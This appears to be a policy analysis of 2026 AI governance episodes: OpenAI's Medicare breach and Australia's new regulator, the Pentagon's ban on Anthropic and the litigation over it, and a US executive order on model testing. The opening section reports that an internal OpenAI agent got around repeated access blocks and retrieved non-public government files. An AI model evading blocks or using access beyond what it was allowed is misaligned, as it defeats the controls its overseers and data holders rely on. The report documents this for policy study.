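Nobody outside OpenAI could have seen the event behind the second scandal. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, in June, and that the government was not told until September. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public models. OpenAI had set it to research medical spending, and after it was repeatedly blocked, it found an unauthorized way around the blocks and retrieved public and non-public files. The portal holds statistics, and investigators found no sign that the agent had reached anyone's personal records.

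In November, at a senator's request, a minister released almost 100 pages of official emails and messages that show when each delay happened. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the breach happened on June 19, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by August 12, during a review of billions of agent runs. On September 10 the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff noticed the email the next afternoon. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on September 24.

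So the breach went unrecorded for up to 54 days, OpenAI then took at least 29 to tell anyone in Australia, and the government took another 14 to tell Australians. The last delay was the government's own. Officials had some excuse, since they first had to confirm that the report was genuine. But the official review, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, found that agencies were slow to consider the wider implications because their procedures were designed for malicious attacks. (PM&C is the prime minister's own department.)

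Albanese disclosed the breach himself at a press conference in New York during the United Nations General Assembly. He said he had spoken to Sam Altman that day to express "extreme concern", and that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report the breach (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). He announced a task force to review the incident, asked for advice on whether to refer it to the police, and sent it to a parliamentary committee on AI. When a reporter asked whether he had timed the disclosure to help his case for international AI rules, Albanese replied that he had been establishing the facts.

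The story then dominated the Australian news. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*, attributes this partly to Medicare's standing as one of the country's most prized institutions and to the medical information it holds about most residents. The public was already wary of AI. In a Lowy Institute poll that June, 64 percent of Australians said its risks outweighed its benefits, and 34 percent said the opposite. Albanese tried to keep the incident in proportion, calling it serious but saying that it was not malicious and that there was no evidence of harm.

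OpenAI's position worsened when the premier of New South Wales said that an agent had also entered a crime research database in his state. On September 28, OpenAI apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and conceded that it should have responded better. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, admitted under questioning by Australian lawmakers on October 6 that the company had botched its response.

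### From standards to a regulator

McGuirk (2026) reports in *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* that on November 10 Albanese announced that Australia would create an AI safety regulator. It would enforce mandatory standards on every frontier AI company that wants to operate in the country. Companies would have to keep security controls in place throughout a model's development and quickly report incidents to the government, including "misaligned behavior" that conflicts with the developer's intentions. The AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, would assess models independently, and companies that refused the checks would face penalties. The government did not say how large the penalties would be.

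It also accepted all 18 recommendations of the rapid review. One was to consider changing the criminal law, possibly by adding an offense of "failure to prevent" harm. A company would commit this offense if a model it had developed caused harm and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The offense would address cases like the Medicare breach, where hacking laws are hard to apply because they generally require a person who meant to gain access.

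The Australian government had already chosen, in its National AI Plan of December 2025, to rely on existing laws and regulators. *Keep Australians safe*, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' section of that plan, describes established laws as the foundation for dealing with AI risks, with the new AI Safety Institute to advise on them. Ministers had also dropped their own proposal for an advisory body of AI experts. Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026) criticized that decision in March in *Australia's official plan for AI safety*.

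The government changed course in July, after the breach but two months before learning of it. Albanese announced an Office of AI in his department to design national standards. FBC News' *'Just more bureaucracy'* (2026) describes the earlier approach as case-by-case and mentions months of pressure from both the technology industry and advocates. The July plan was mainly about the economy. SBS News' *Albanese reveals 'world-first' AI plan amid 'doomed to failure' call* (2026) lists the plan's subjects as energy, copyright, productivity, education and labor rights, and Albanese argued that clear rules would attract investors. Separate work on children and national security dealt with safety. David Shoebridge, a Greens senator, thought the plan favored large technology companies and called for an independent AI regulator, according to The Nightly's *Australia’s new AI plan puts big tech companies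 ahead of Aussies*. The government announced an independent regulator four months later.

### New policy or faster policy?

The same comparison is possible for the other governments.

| Measure | Before the publicity | After it |
|---|---|---|
| British crime of creating intimate images | Parliament had passed it in June 2025, but ministers had not brought it into force | In force within about a month |
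| British ban on nudification tools | Ministers had announced it in December 2025 | Ministers put it in a bill already before Parliament |
| EU ban on "nudifier" AI | Absent from the Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act | Negotiators agreed on it in May 2026 |
| Pentagon's use of Grok | Announced in December 2025 | Went ahead |
| Australian AI standards | Announced in July 2026, with laws to start in 2027 | Stronger on safety, still due in 2027 |
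| Australian AI regulator | An opposition demand | Government policy |

Britain is the clearest example of publicity speeding up a decision. For half a year its government had the power to criminalize the creation of these images, but it used that power only when Grok was in the headlines. No other explanation accounts for that timing nearly as well. The EU's ban is better evidence that publicity can create policy, since the Commission had left nudification out of the AI Act amendments it proposed six weeks before the scandal. But if those amendments had not already been under negotiation, a ban would probably have taken years, which fits Kingdon's account of proposals and problems meeting at the right moment.

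It is harder to judge how much the breach changed policy in Australia. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026), a Reuters report, says the government had already toughened its language on regulation before it disclosed the breach. The government might also have created a regulator anyway, since mandatory standards need someone to enforce them. But it had spent the previous year avoiding new AI bodies with legal powers, and it could have given the job to an existing agency. The duty to report incidents quickly has the clearest link to the breach, because it addresses what OpenAI did wrong. Companies that suffered an intrusion already had to disclose it within 72 hours, and the breach drew attention to the lack of a similar duty for companies whose models cause one.

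The breach and its coverage may also have had different effects. Albanese knew before any journalist did, and he announced the task force along with the news, so coverage did not prompt the first response. Coverage also did not cause Australia to join more than 20 other countries on September 21 in calling for control of frontier models, although Pearlman writes that the government used the breach to strengthen its case for doing so. But officials were already thinking about publicity, and the released messages show staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. After September 24, coverage made it much harder to treat the breach as a minor security fault, even though the damage was minor. According to the review, the incident was significant for what it revealed about Australia's preparedness and was a "galvanising opportunity".

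Electoral interest, like the media coverage, gave Australian ministers a reason to act. Henry Fraser, a technology lawyer at Queensland University of Technology, told Reuters that if ministers expected American retaliation, they had decided that local concern about AI still favored action. Australia had already angered the Trump administration by banning children under 16 from social media, and had kept the ban.

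None of the November measures punishes OpenAI for the Medicare breach. Several Australian experts wanted the government to prosecute the company, but it remained unclear whether the breach was illegal, and Albanese did not answer directly when a reporter asked about charges. OpenAI and Anthropic both planned very large data centers in Australia that still needed approval. The review advised the government to exchange staff with frontier labs and encourage them to do more research in the country.

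## The Pentagon's ban on Anthropic

The US government took much harsher action against Anthropic, over two contract conditions, than Australia took against OpenAI. In February 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had never put on an American company. Anthropic sued in two courts, and the judges disagreed about whether the government acted because of a contract term or because of the company's public statements.

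### Suspicion of Anthropic in 2025

On July 23, 2025, Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and to write both principles into their contracts. A vendor that breaks them can lose the contract and have to pay for removing the model. Trump's main example was a model that had changed the race or sex of popes and Founding Fathers in pictures, as Google's Gemini had done in 2024. The order allows exceptions for national security systems.

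Trump did not mention Anthropic in the order, but The Wall Street Journal reported that officials close to David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had looked into whether Anthropic's model, Claude, was "woke". Sacks had other reasons to doubt that the company would support Trump's agenda. It had hired several of President Biden's AI officials, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had gone to the World Economic Forum in Davos instead of Trump's inauguration. It also had ties to Open Philanthropy, a large funder associated with effective altruism. That movement tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and has funded much of the research on AI risk. By September, Anthropic's limits on surveillance were causing friction over work for the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement. A month later, Sacks publicly accused the company of regulatory capture.

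None of this stopped the government from buying Claude. Defense and intelligence agencies had used it since 2024, and Anthropic had received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The company won its Pentagon contract in July 2025. In August, a month after the "woke AI" order, it agreed with the General Services Administration to supply Claude to all three branches of government. Political suspicion was therefore not enough to cause a ban, though it may have made officials quicker to assume the worst once a dispute began.

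### Two limits on the use of Claude

Most of what is known about the negotiations comes from the undisputed facts in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses".

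Anthropic gave up most of its limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude. Its rules already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It kept its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and kill targets without a human decision. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run these weapons, given the harm a mistake could cause. He also argued that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. For example, the government can buy records of people's movements from data brokers, and AI could combine millions of them into detailed profiles, which was impractical for analysts to do by hand.

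The limits were only promises in a contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce the limits. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it found the terms unacceptable.

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract. Three days later, in his speech on Grok, he rejected models that would not let the military fight wars. Semafor reported that he had Anthropic in mind. Other news organizations soon described the dispute, citing unnamed people familiar with it. In January, Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and he discussed the subject with The New York Times on February 12. In private emails, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary of war handling the negotiations, complained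 about the "noise" in the press.

Axios then reported that the military had used Claude in the January 3 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's part in an operation, and Michael took the question as a sign that the company might interfere with military operations. Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the Maduro operation.

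### The last week of February

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to an Anthropic executive whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". He threatened to designate the company a supply chain risk if it refused, and to keep it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might treat Claude as essential to the military and use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private production for national defense, to make Anthropic supply it without limits.

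Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" accept. Michael called him "a liar" with a "God-complex" on X that night. At 3:47 the next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump announced the ban on Truth Social. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase out its products, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not cooperate.

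About an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" and of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'". He ordered the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred a company that sold boots to the Army from using Claude to answer customer emails.

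Agencies obeyed within hours. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on a shared government platform, and a State Department official gave instructions "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract with the comment "I think we are very close here". The same day, Anthropic received two letters from Hegseth, each designating it a supply chain risk under a different law.

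### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's best argument is that elected officials should decide how the military uses AI. Voters choose the president and Congress, who decide when the country fights and what its forces may do. Voters did not elect Amodei and cannot remove him. If a use of AI is legal, a supplier that forbids it puts its judgment above that of the people's representatives. If the law is too weak, Congress should change it. People who like Anthropic's limits might think differently about a supplier that refused to let its software help defend Taiwan.

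The Pentagon also has a practical argument. It is unclear what counts as "autonomous warfare", because a system that shoots down incoming missiles may have to fire faster than a person can approve each shot. Michael said that at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company for permission to make an exception. A commander under attack would not have time for that call. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, objected to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when the supplier of an essential system keeps control over its lawful military uses.

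These are strong reasons for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which Anthropic never disputed it had the right to do. They don't explain why the Treasury or a boot maker should stop using Claude. The promise to obey the law is also weaker than it sounds, since the government's own lawyers initially decide what is lawful, and much of the restraint on autonomous weapons is a department policy that the secretary can rewrite. Still, Anthropic responded to that problem by keeping part of the decision for itself, and someone can distrust the Pentagon's lawyers without trusting a company's.

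Anthropic's two limits were narrower than much of the public debate suggested. In June, Bloomberg asked Amodei about the strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran. He said he did not know whether Claude had been used in it, but that such a use would not have violated either limit.

### How the public responded

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work on the night of February 27, hours after the ban and hours before the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Many users took sides. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that American downloads of Claude rose 37 percent on February 27 and another 51 percent on February 28, when uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295 percent from the day before. Amodei told his staff that the public saw them as "the heroes" and that Claude was second in Apple's App Store. By the evening of February 28 it was first. In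 early March Anthropic said that more than a million people a day were signing up.

These figures show a surge but not how many people switched from ChatGPT to Claude. The estimates give the growth in uninstalls but not their number, which may be small relative to ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users. Claude had also been gaining users since a Super Bowl advertisement earlier in February. People who switch apps in protest are a small, self-selected group, so their behavior does not show what most Americans thought of the dispute.

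Workers at other labs also supported Anthropic. By February 27, more than 300 Google employees and 60 OpenAI employees had signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their companies to refuse the same two uses. In March, 38 people who worked on AI at major companies told Lin's court that the ban discouraged professional debate about the technology's dangers. The libertarian Cato Institute and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, joined the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026). Former judges, retired military officers, Catholic theologians and technology trade associations filed briefs in the Washington case. The docket in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists no outside brief supporting the government before the court's first decision in April.

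Some investors, however, backed away from Anthropic. 1789 Capital, a venture firm associated with Donald Trump Jr., dropped a plan to invest hundreds of millions of dollars in the company.

### OpenAI changes its deal

The criticism had its clearest effect on OpenAI. Sam Altman had said he shared Anthropic's two limits and opposed the designation, but OpenAI's contract allowed the Pentagon to use its models for all lawful purposes. The company argued that it had protected the limits by citing existing laws and policies in the contract, running the models only in the cloud, and keeping its own safety systems and engineers involved. In a message to staff, Amodei called these protections "safety theater" and wrote that the administration disliked Anthropic for supporting regulation and not supporting Trump. He apologized for the message after it leaked.

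On March 2, three days after announcing the deal, Altman said that OpenAI should not have rushed it and that it had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI and the Pentagon added a clause saying the models "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. The Pentagon also agreed that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency could not use the models without a further contract change. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned a few days later, saying that surveillance and lethal autonomy had deserved more deliberation.

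Publicity almost certainly caused this change. OpenAI had already signed, the Pentagon was not asking for new limits, and Altman linked the revision to the reaction. Publicity could have this effect even if officials did not care about public opinion, because OpenAI cared about its users and staff, and the Pentagon wanted OpenAI's models.

The deal also provides the closest available comparison to a controlled one, though it is imperfect. Within a week, the Pentagon banned Anthropic, which insisted on a limit on domestic surveillance, and accepted a similar-sounding limit from OpenAI. This suggests that the Pentagon objected to more than the subject of the limit. But the two labs' terms differed. OpenAI accepted the principle of "all lawful" use, and its new clause begins by referring to existing law, so it may forbid little that was legal before. The word "intentionally" narrows the clause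 further. Anthropic wanted limits that would hold even where the law allowed the use.

### When criticism by officials becomes illegal

Officials may criticize a company as harshly as they like, so Trump's and Michael's insults alone broke no law. The First Amendment becomes relevant when officials use government power, or threaten to use it, because of what someone has said.

The Supreme Court distinguished persuasion from coercion in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of publications it considered unsuitable for young people. It had no power to ban anything, but it thanked distributors in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers then visited distributors to ask what they had done in response. The Court held that this was censorship, even though no one had been charged.

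In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court applied the rule to pressure on a speaker's business partners. The National Rifle Association alleged that New York's chief insurance regulator, Maria Vullo, had offered to overlook violations by the insurer Lloyd's if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court ruled unanimously that such an offer, if Vullo made it, was unconstitutional. Judges consider the official's words and tone, the official's power, whether the official mentioned bad consequences for refusing, and whether the listener took it as a threat. Hegseth's order to defense contractors resembles Vullo's alleged offer because each involved using power over third parties to isolate an organization.

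Anthropic's main claim was retaliation, which concerns punishment for speech that has already happened. A company must prove three things:

1. It engaged in speech that the Constitution protects.
2. The government's response would discourage an ordinary person from continuing to speak.
3. The speech was a substantial motive for the response.

If it succeeds, the government can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing without the speech. Proving that it *could* have done so for a legitimate reason is not enough.

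Government contractors' speech has somewhat less protection than the public's, because the government also has to run its operations. In 1996 the Supreme Court held that a Kansas county could not freely end a trash hauler's contract because he had criticized its commissioners, but that judges must weigh such speech against the government's interests as a customer. Whether that balancing test applied to Anthropic depended on whether the government had acted only as a customer.

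### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws, and Congress assigned review of actions under the second to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Congress passed it in | 2010 | 2018 |
| The risk it covers | That an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | That "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
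| Effect on Anthropic | Excluded from supplying national security systems | Excluded from supplying the department, directly or through its contractors |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| First decision | Suspended, March 26, 2026 | Left in force, April 8, 2026 |
| Latest decision | Struck down, August 27, 2026 | Upheld, September 25, 2026 |

The San Francisco case also covered Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, for which neither man had cited any law.

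### Judge Lin's rulings

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) suspended all these measures while the case continued. Lin did not decide who was right about military AI, and wrote that the Pentagon could simply stop using Claude. But she thought the government had gone much further than its stated concerns required, and called the ban "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". It covered even a website for the National Endowment for the Arts, which had no apparent connection to defending the military chain of command.

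Her best evidence was a four-page memo that Michael wrote on March 2 to justify the designation. He wrote that Anthropic's "risk level" rose during the negotiations when the company insisted on its terms, and again when it claimed what he called "an approval role" in operations. Next, he wrote, Anthropic used the talks for its own public relations and engaged in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The questions about a military operation came last in his account. Press statements were thus one of several reasons Michael gave for the designation.

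This internal document is close to what Van Evera would call a smoking gun. Michael wrote it three days after Trump and Hegseth announced their decisions, so it can't directly show what they were thinking. But officials who write a justification afterwards usually leave out motives that could lose them a lawsuit. Michael evidently didn't see criticism in the press as an improper reason, which makes it more likely that he was being candid.

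When Lin gave her final ruling in August, the government's lawyers argued that the dispute was over a contract term, not speech, and that the department would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused privately. They said that officials had kept negotiating after the company's public statements, which they would not have done if they had wanted to punish it for speaking. The lawyers also argued that the questions about the military operation, together with a 2025 episode in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, gave the department reason to fear that Anthropic might secretly alter a future version of Claude.

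Lin was not persuaded, for several reasons. The two limits had been in force throughout the Pentagon's use of Claude, while officials praised it and granted security clearances, and nobody had recorded a concern about supply chain risk until the dispute became public. The CDC had been using an ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had helped fix the problem. Michael had described an "unacceptable national security threat" on March 2, but he sent a friendly email two days later, and in April the government held talks with Anthropic about using its new model, Mythos, for cybersecurity. Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of the company while privately hoping for a deal.

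She also found no support for the government's security case. Michael had warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during a military operation. The company submitted evidence that it cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the department tests each new version before use. The government offered nothing to contradict this and instead cited the risk of a "poisoned" update. It eventually conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, which left a lack of trust as its only objection specific to Anthropic.

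Section 3252 did not apply either, in Lin's view. Congress wrote it to counter hidden sabotage by hostile actors, and Anthropic had stated its limits openly. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He asserted that no milder measure would work but named none that he had considered. The risk assessment should have come from the department's intelligence under secretary, not from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. Anthropic had no chance to answer the accusations beforehand, which violated its right to due process.

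Hegseth's order to contractors was the easiest part to decide, since the government admitted that no law authorized it. But Lin rejected one of Anthropic's claims, that Trump had exceeded the president's constitutional powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken no final action. At the July hearing, she had asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and its lawyer would not answer yes or no.

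### The D.C. Circuit's rulings

The judges in Washington saw the dispute differently from the start. The D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026) of April 8 refused to suspend the second designation while they considered it. They called the legal questions "novel and difficult" and weighed the harm to each side without deciding whether the designation was legal. Anthropic would probably never recover the money it lost, but the judges thought the loss fairly contained and, citing Amodei's remark about the App Store, noted that the company might even have gained from the publicity. A suspension would have forced the military to keep dealing with "an unwanted vendor of critical AI services" during a war.

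So the public's support for Anthropic counted slightly against the company in court. The government also used the ruling for publicity. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called it "a resounding victory", according to a Fox News story carried by the radio station WFMD, although the judges had put off deciding the main question.

The D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon on September 25 by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog report that quotes the opinion at length, describes how Judge Gregory Katsas read the 2018 law. The law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its use, and Katsas held that this requires no bad motive. Anthropic trains each version of Claude to refuse certain things. Katsas had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but he held that the definition "turns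 on what Anthropic does, not why". He also held that it did not matter that Anthropic could not reach models already installed, because the Pentagon could not keep using old models "trapped in amber".

This argument is better than the one about a remote off switch, because a military that depends on a model needs new versions, and the supplier decides how each will behave. But it applies to every AI lab. All of them train their models to refuse some requests, so on this reading the secretary could designate any of them.

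Judge Karen Henderson dissented on that ground. She thought "manipulate" must mean something deceptive because it appears in a list with sabotage and malicious functions. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Kevin Frazier, in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), likewise criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it meant. CCIA, a trade association that represents large technology companies, complained of uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

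The majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy is speech protected by the Constitution but found no link between it and the designation. The judges wrote that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department "deemed essential", not because the company supported regulating AI.

### Did publicity cause the ban?

The two courts contradict each other less than the headlines suggested. Katsas and his colleagues reviewed only the Pentagon's decision to remove a supplier from its own work. Lin reviewed that kind of exclusion together with a government-wide ban and a boycott by private companies. The contract dispute explains the exclusion well but explains the ban and the boycott poorly. The courts also focused on different speech. The majority in Washington answered the claim that officials had punished Anthropic for favoring regulation. Lin relied mostly on Anthropic's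 public criticism of the Pentagon's demand, which Michael had complained about in his memo.

The appointing president's party doesn't fully explain the split. Biden appointed Lin, and Trump appointed both judges in the Washington majority, but a Republican president also appointed Henderson, who dissented.

The order of events partly supports each side. Lin stressed that the ban came the day after Amodei's statement. But Hegseth had threatened nearly all of it on February 24, including exclusion from other agencies, and had tied the threat to the contract term, so the February 26 statement can't have given him the idea. The earlier coverage could have, since he made the threat after six weeks of news reports, Amodei's essay and the interview. But he had already ordered the new contract language by then, so a clash over the two limits was likely even without press coverage.

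The Pentagon would probably have stopped using Claude even without the public quarrel, because neither side would give way on the contract. Without the quarrel, though, it is much harder to explain why Trump extended the ban to every agency, or why Hegseth claimed a power over contractors that his own lawyers could not defend. Once the dispute was in the news, ending the contract quietly would have looked like a defeat for Hegseth. Political dislike of Anthropic is the main rival explanation for how far they went, and the language of both men's posts supports it. But that dislike was at least a year old, and the government kept buying Claude for most of that year.

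No one has shown that voters' opinions played any part in the ban. The audience that mattered seems to have been only Trump, Hegseth and the other companies that might have copied Anthropic.

### Winning in court and losing the customer

Lin's injunction protected much of Anthropic's other business. After the designation, more than a hundred corporate customers had contacted the company in alarm, and it had feared losing billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 alone. The government's lawyers later cited reports of Anthropic's growing revenue to argue that the company had suffered no real damage. Lin replied that because her injunction was in place after March, revenue figures from that period did not show what the ban would have done.

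She could not restore Anthropic's business with the Pentagon. Her order explicitly left the department free to choose other suppliers, and the second designation stayed in force throughout. In early March, the department's chief information officer had ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, a deadline that fell at the start of September. By the autumn, the department had signed up eight other AI companies for its classified networks and said it had stopped using Anthropic's products, including in Maven, a targeting system made by Palantir that had relied on Claude.

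On October 13, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the September ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Samuel Morse (2026) wrote on November 20 that the judges would probably agree to rehear it, because the full court had overturned rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal against Lin's March injunction had been on hold in another court since the spring, pending the result in Washington. If Anthropic wins both cases, the label will be removed, but the Pentagon still won't have to buy Claude.

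## The executive order on testing AI models

In April 2026, while Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court, it announced that it would not release its Claude Mythos model to the public because the model was so good at breaking into software. The model frightened officials in other parts of the government. Over the next two months, officials drafted an executive order on testing such models, and President Trump called off the signing hours before it was due, then signed a nearly identical order in private.

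### Mythos and the officials it alarmed

The administration had shown little interest in AI safety until then. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order requiring AI companies to share safety test results with the government. Three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future.

Anthropic said Mythos could find and exploit "zero-day" flaws, which a program's makers don't yet know about, in every major operating system and web browser. Mythos could also combine several flaws into one attack, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Anthropic gave the US government access to the model, and gave selected technology companies and banks access through a program called Project Glasswing.

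Soon after the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of Wall Street firms to an urgent meeting and warned them about Mythos, according to *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026). The model also alarmed the intelligence agencies, according to NOTUS's *Trump Signs Order Aimed at Giving U.S. Early Access*. Bessent and Powell did not face voters, and their jobs included protecting the banking system. Officials also did not have to rely on news reports to judge the model, because Anthropic had shared it with the government. The first official reaction therefore looks like a response to a security finding, although Anthropic had chosen to publicize that finding.

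For a few weeks the White House seemed ready to regulate AI models much more strictly than it did. On May 6, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said on television that companies should release models only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Fortune (2026). Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, responded on social media that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) also describes a struggle over testing between the Commerce Department, which wanted to keep the lead role it had through CAISI, and the intelligence agencies, which wanted the job too. The draft that emerged made testing voluntary and ruled out licensing.

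### The canceled signing

Industry officials began receiving details of the draft on Tuesday night, May 19, according to E&E News' *Trump's big AI order could land as soon as Thursday*. On Wednesday the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing in the Oval Office the next afternoon. The White House canceled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying to Washington, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein's *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026).

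David Sacks had stepped down as Trump's AI czar in late March but still advised the White House. Officials had briefed him on the draft, and he had indicated that he could accept it. The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*, which draws on The Washington Post and Politico, says he changed his mind late on Wednesday. He argued that a voluntary review could become mandatory in practice and that future administrations could abuse it. On Thursday morning he called Trump without telling the White House staff.

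Reports conflict on what part Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, played in Trump's decision not to sign the order. The Washington Post reported that calls from both men and Sacks persuaded him. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) says that all three spoke with him between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Semafor reported that Musk and others had succeeded by appealing to sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in Vance's office. But Musk called the Post's account false, writing that Trump "only spoke to me after declining to sign" and that he still didn't know what the order contained. *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026) reports that Meta also said Zuckerberg and Trump had spoken only after the decision.

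Everyone in this dispute had a reason to slant their account. Musk and Zuckerberg both run companies that build advanced models, and neither would want to be blamed for stopping a popular safety measure. White House staff had reason to blame outsiders because their event had just collapsed.

Trump said that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. Sacks made the same argument, but Trump had been saying similar things for more than a year. One of Axios's sources said that Trump "just hates regulation". Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* repeats another explanation from Politico, that some chief executives couldn't attend and planned to send deputies.

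Judging by the timing, Sacks's call was probably the immediate cause of the cancellation. The White House would not have sent invitations on Wednesday if it had expected Trump to refuse, and Sacks's change of mind is the best-documented event between the invitations and the cancellation. Trump's dislike of regulation helps explain why one call was enough.

### What changed in the text

Trump signed the order on June 2 without a ceremony. The leaked draft differs in very few places from the text published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), although early coverage by Axios described the canceled version as having "stricter requirements".

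| Provision | May draft | June 2 order | Who got their way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government access before other trusted partners get the model | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days | Sacks, and largely the companies that wanted 14 days |
| Developers' participation | Voluntary | Voluntary | Sacks, over people who wanted it to be mandatory |
| Bar on reading the order as a licensing scheme | Included | Same wording | Sacks and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy |
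| Who decides which models qualify | Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) | The same | The intelligence agencies |
| Commerce Department's role | Consulted through the head of NIST | Consulted through the secretary, who works through the head of NIST | The Commerce Department, slightly |

The claim crediting Sacks and Baasch comes from an unnamed source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*. If the source is right, they had won the most important concessions before the signing was canceled, since the draft was already voluntary and ruled out licensing. The cancellation mainly shortened the review, from 90 days to 30, though some companies had wanted 14.

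Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vance who now works for a lobbying firm, wrote in BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that Sacks had perhaps won the battle to delay the order but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway".

The testing process has several steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, using classified tests of the model's hacking ability.
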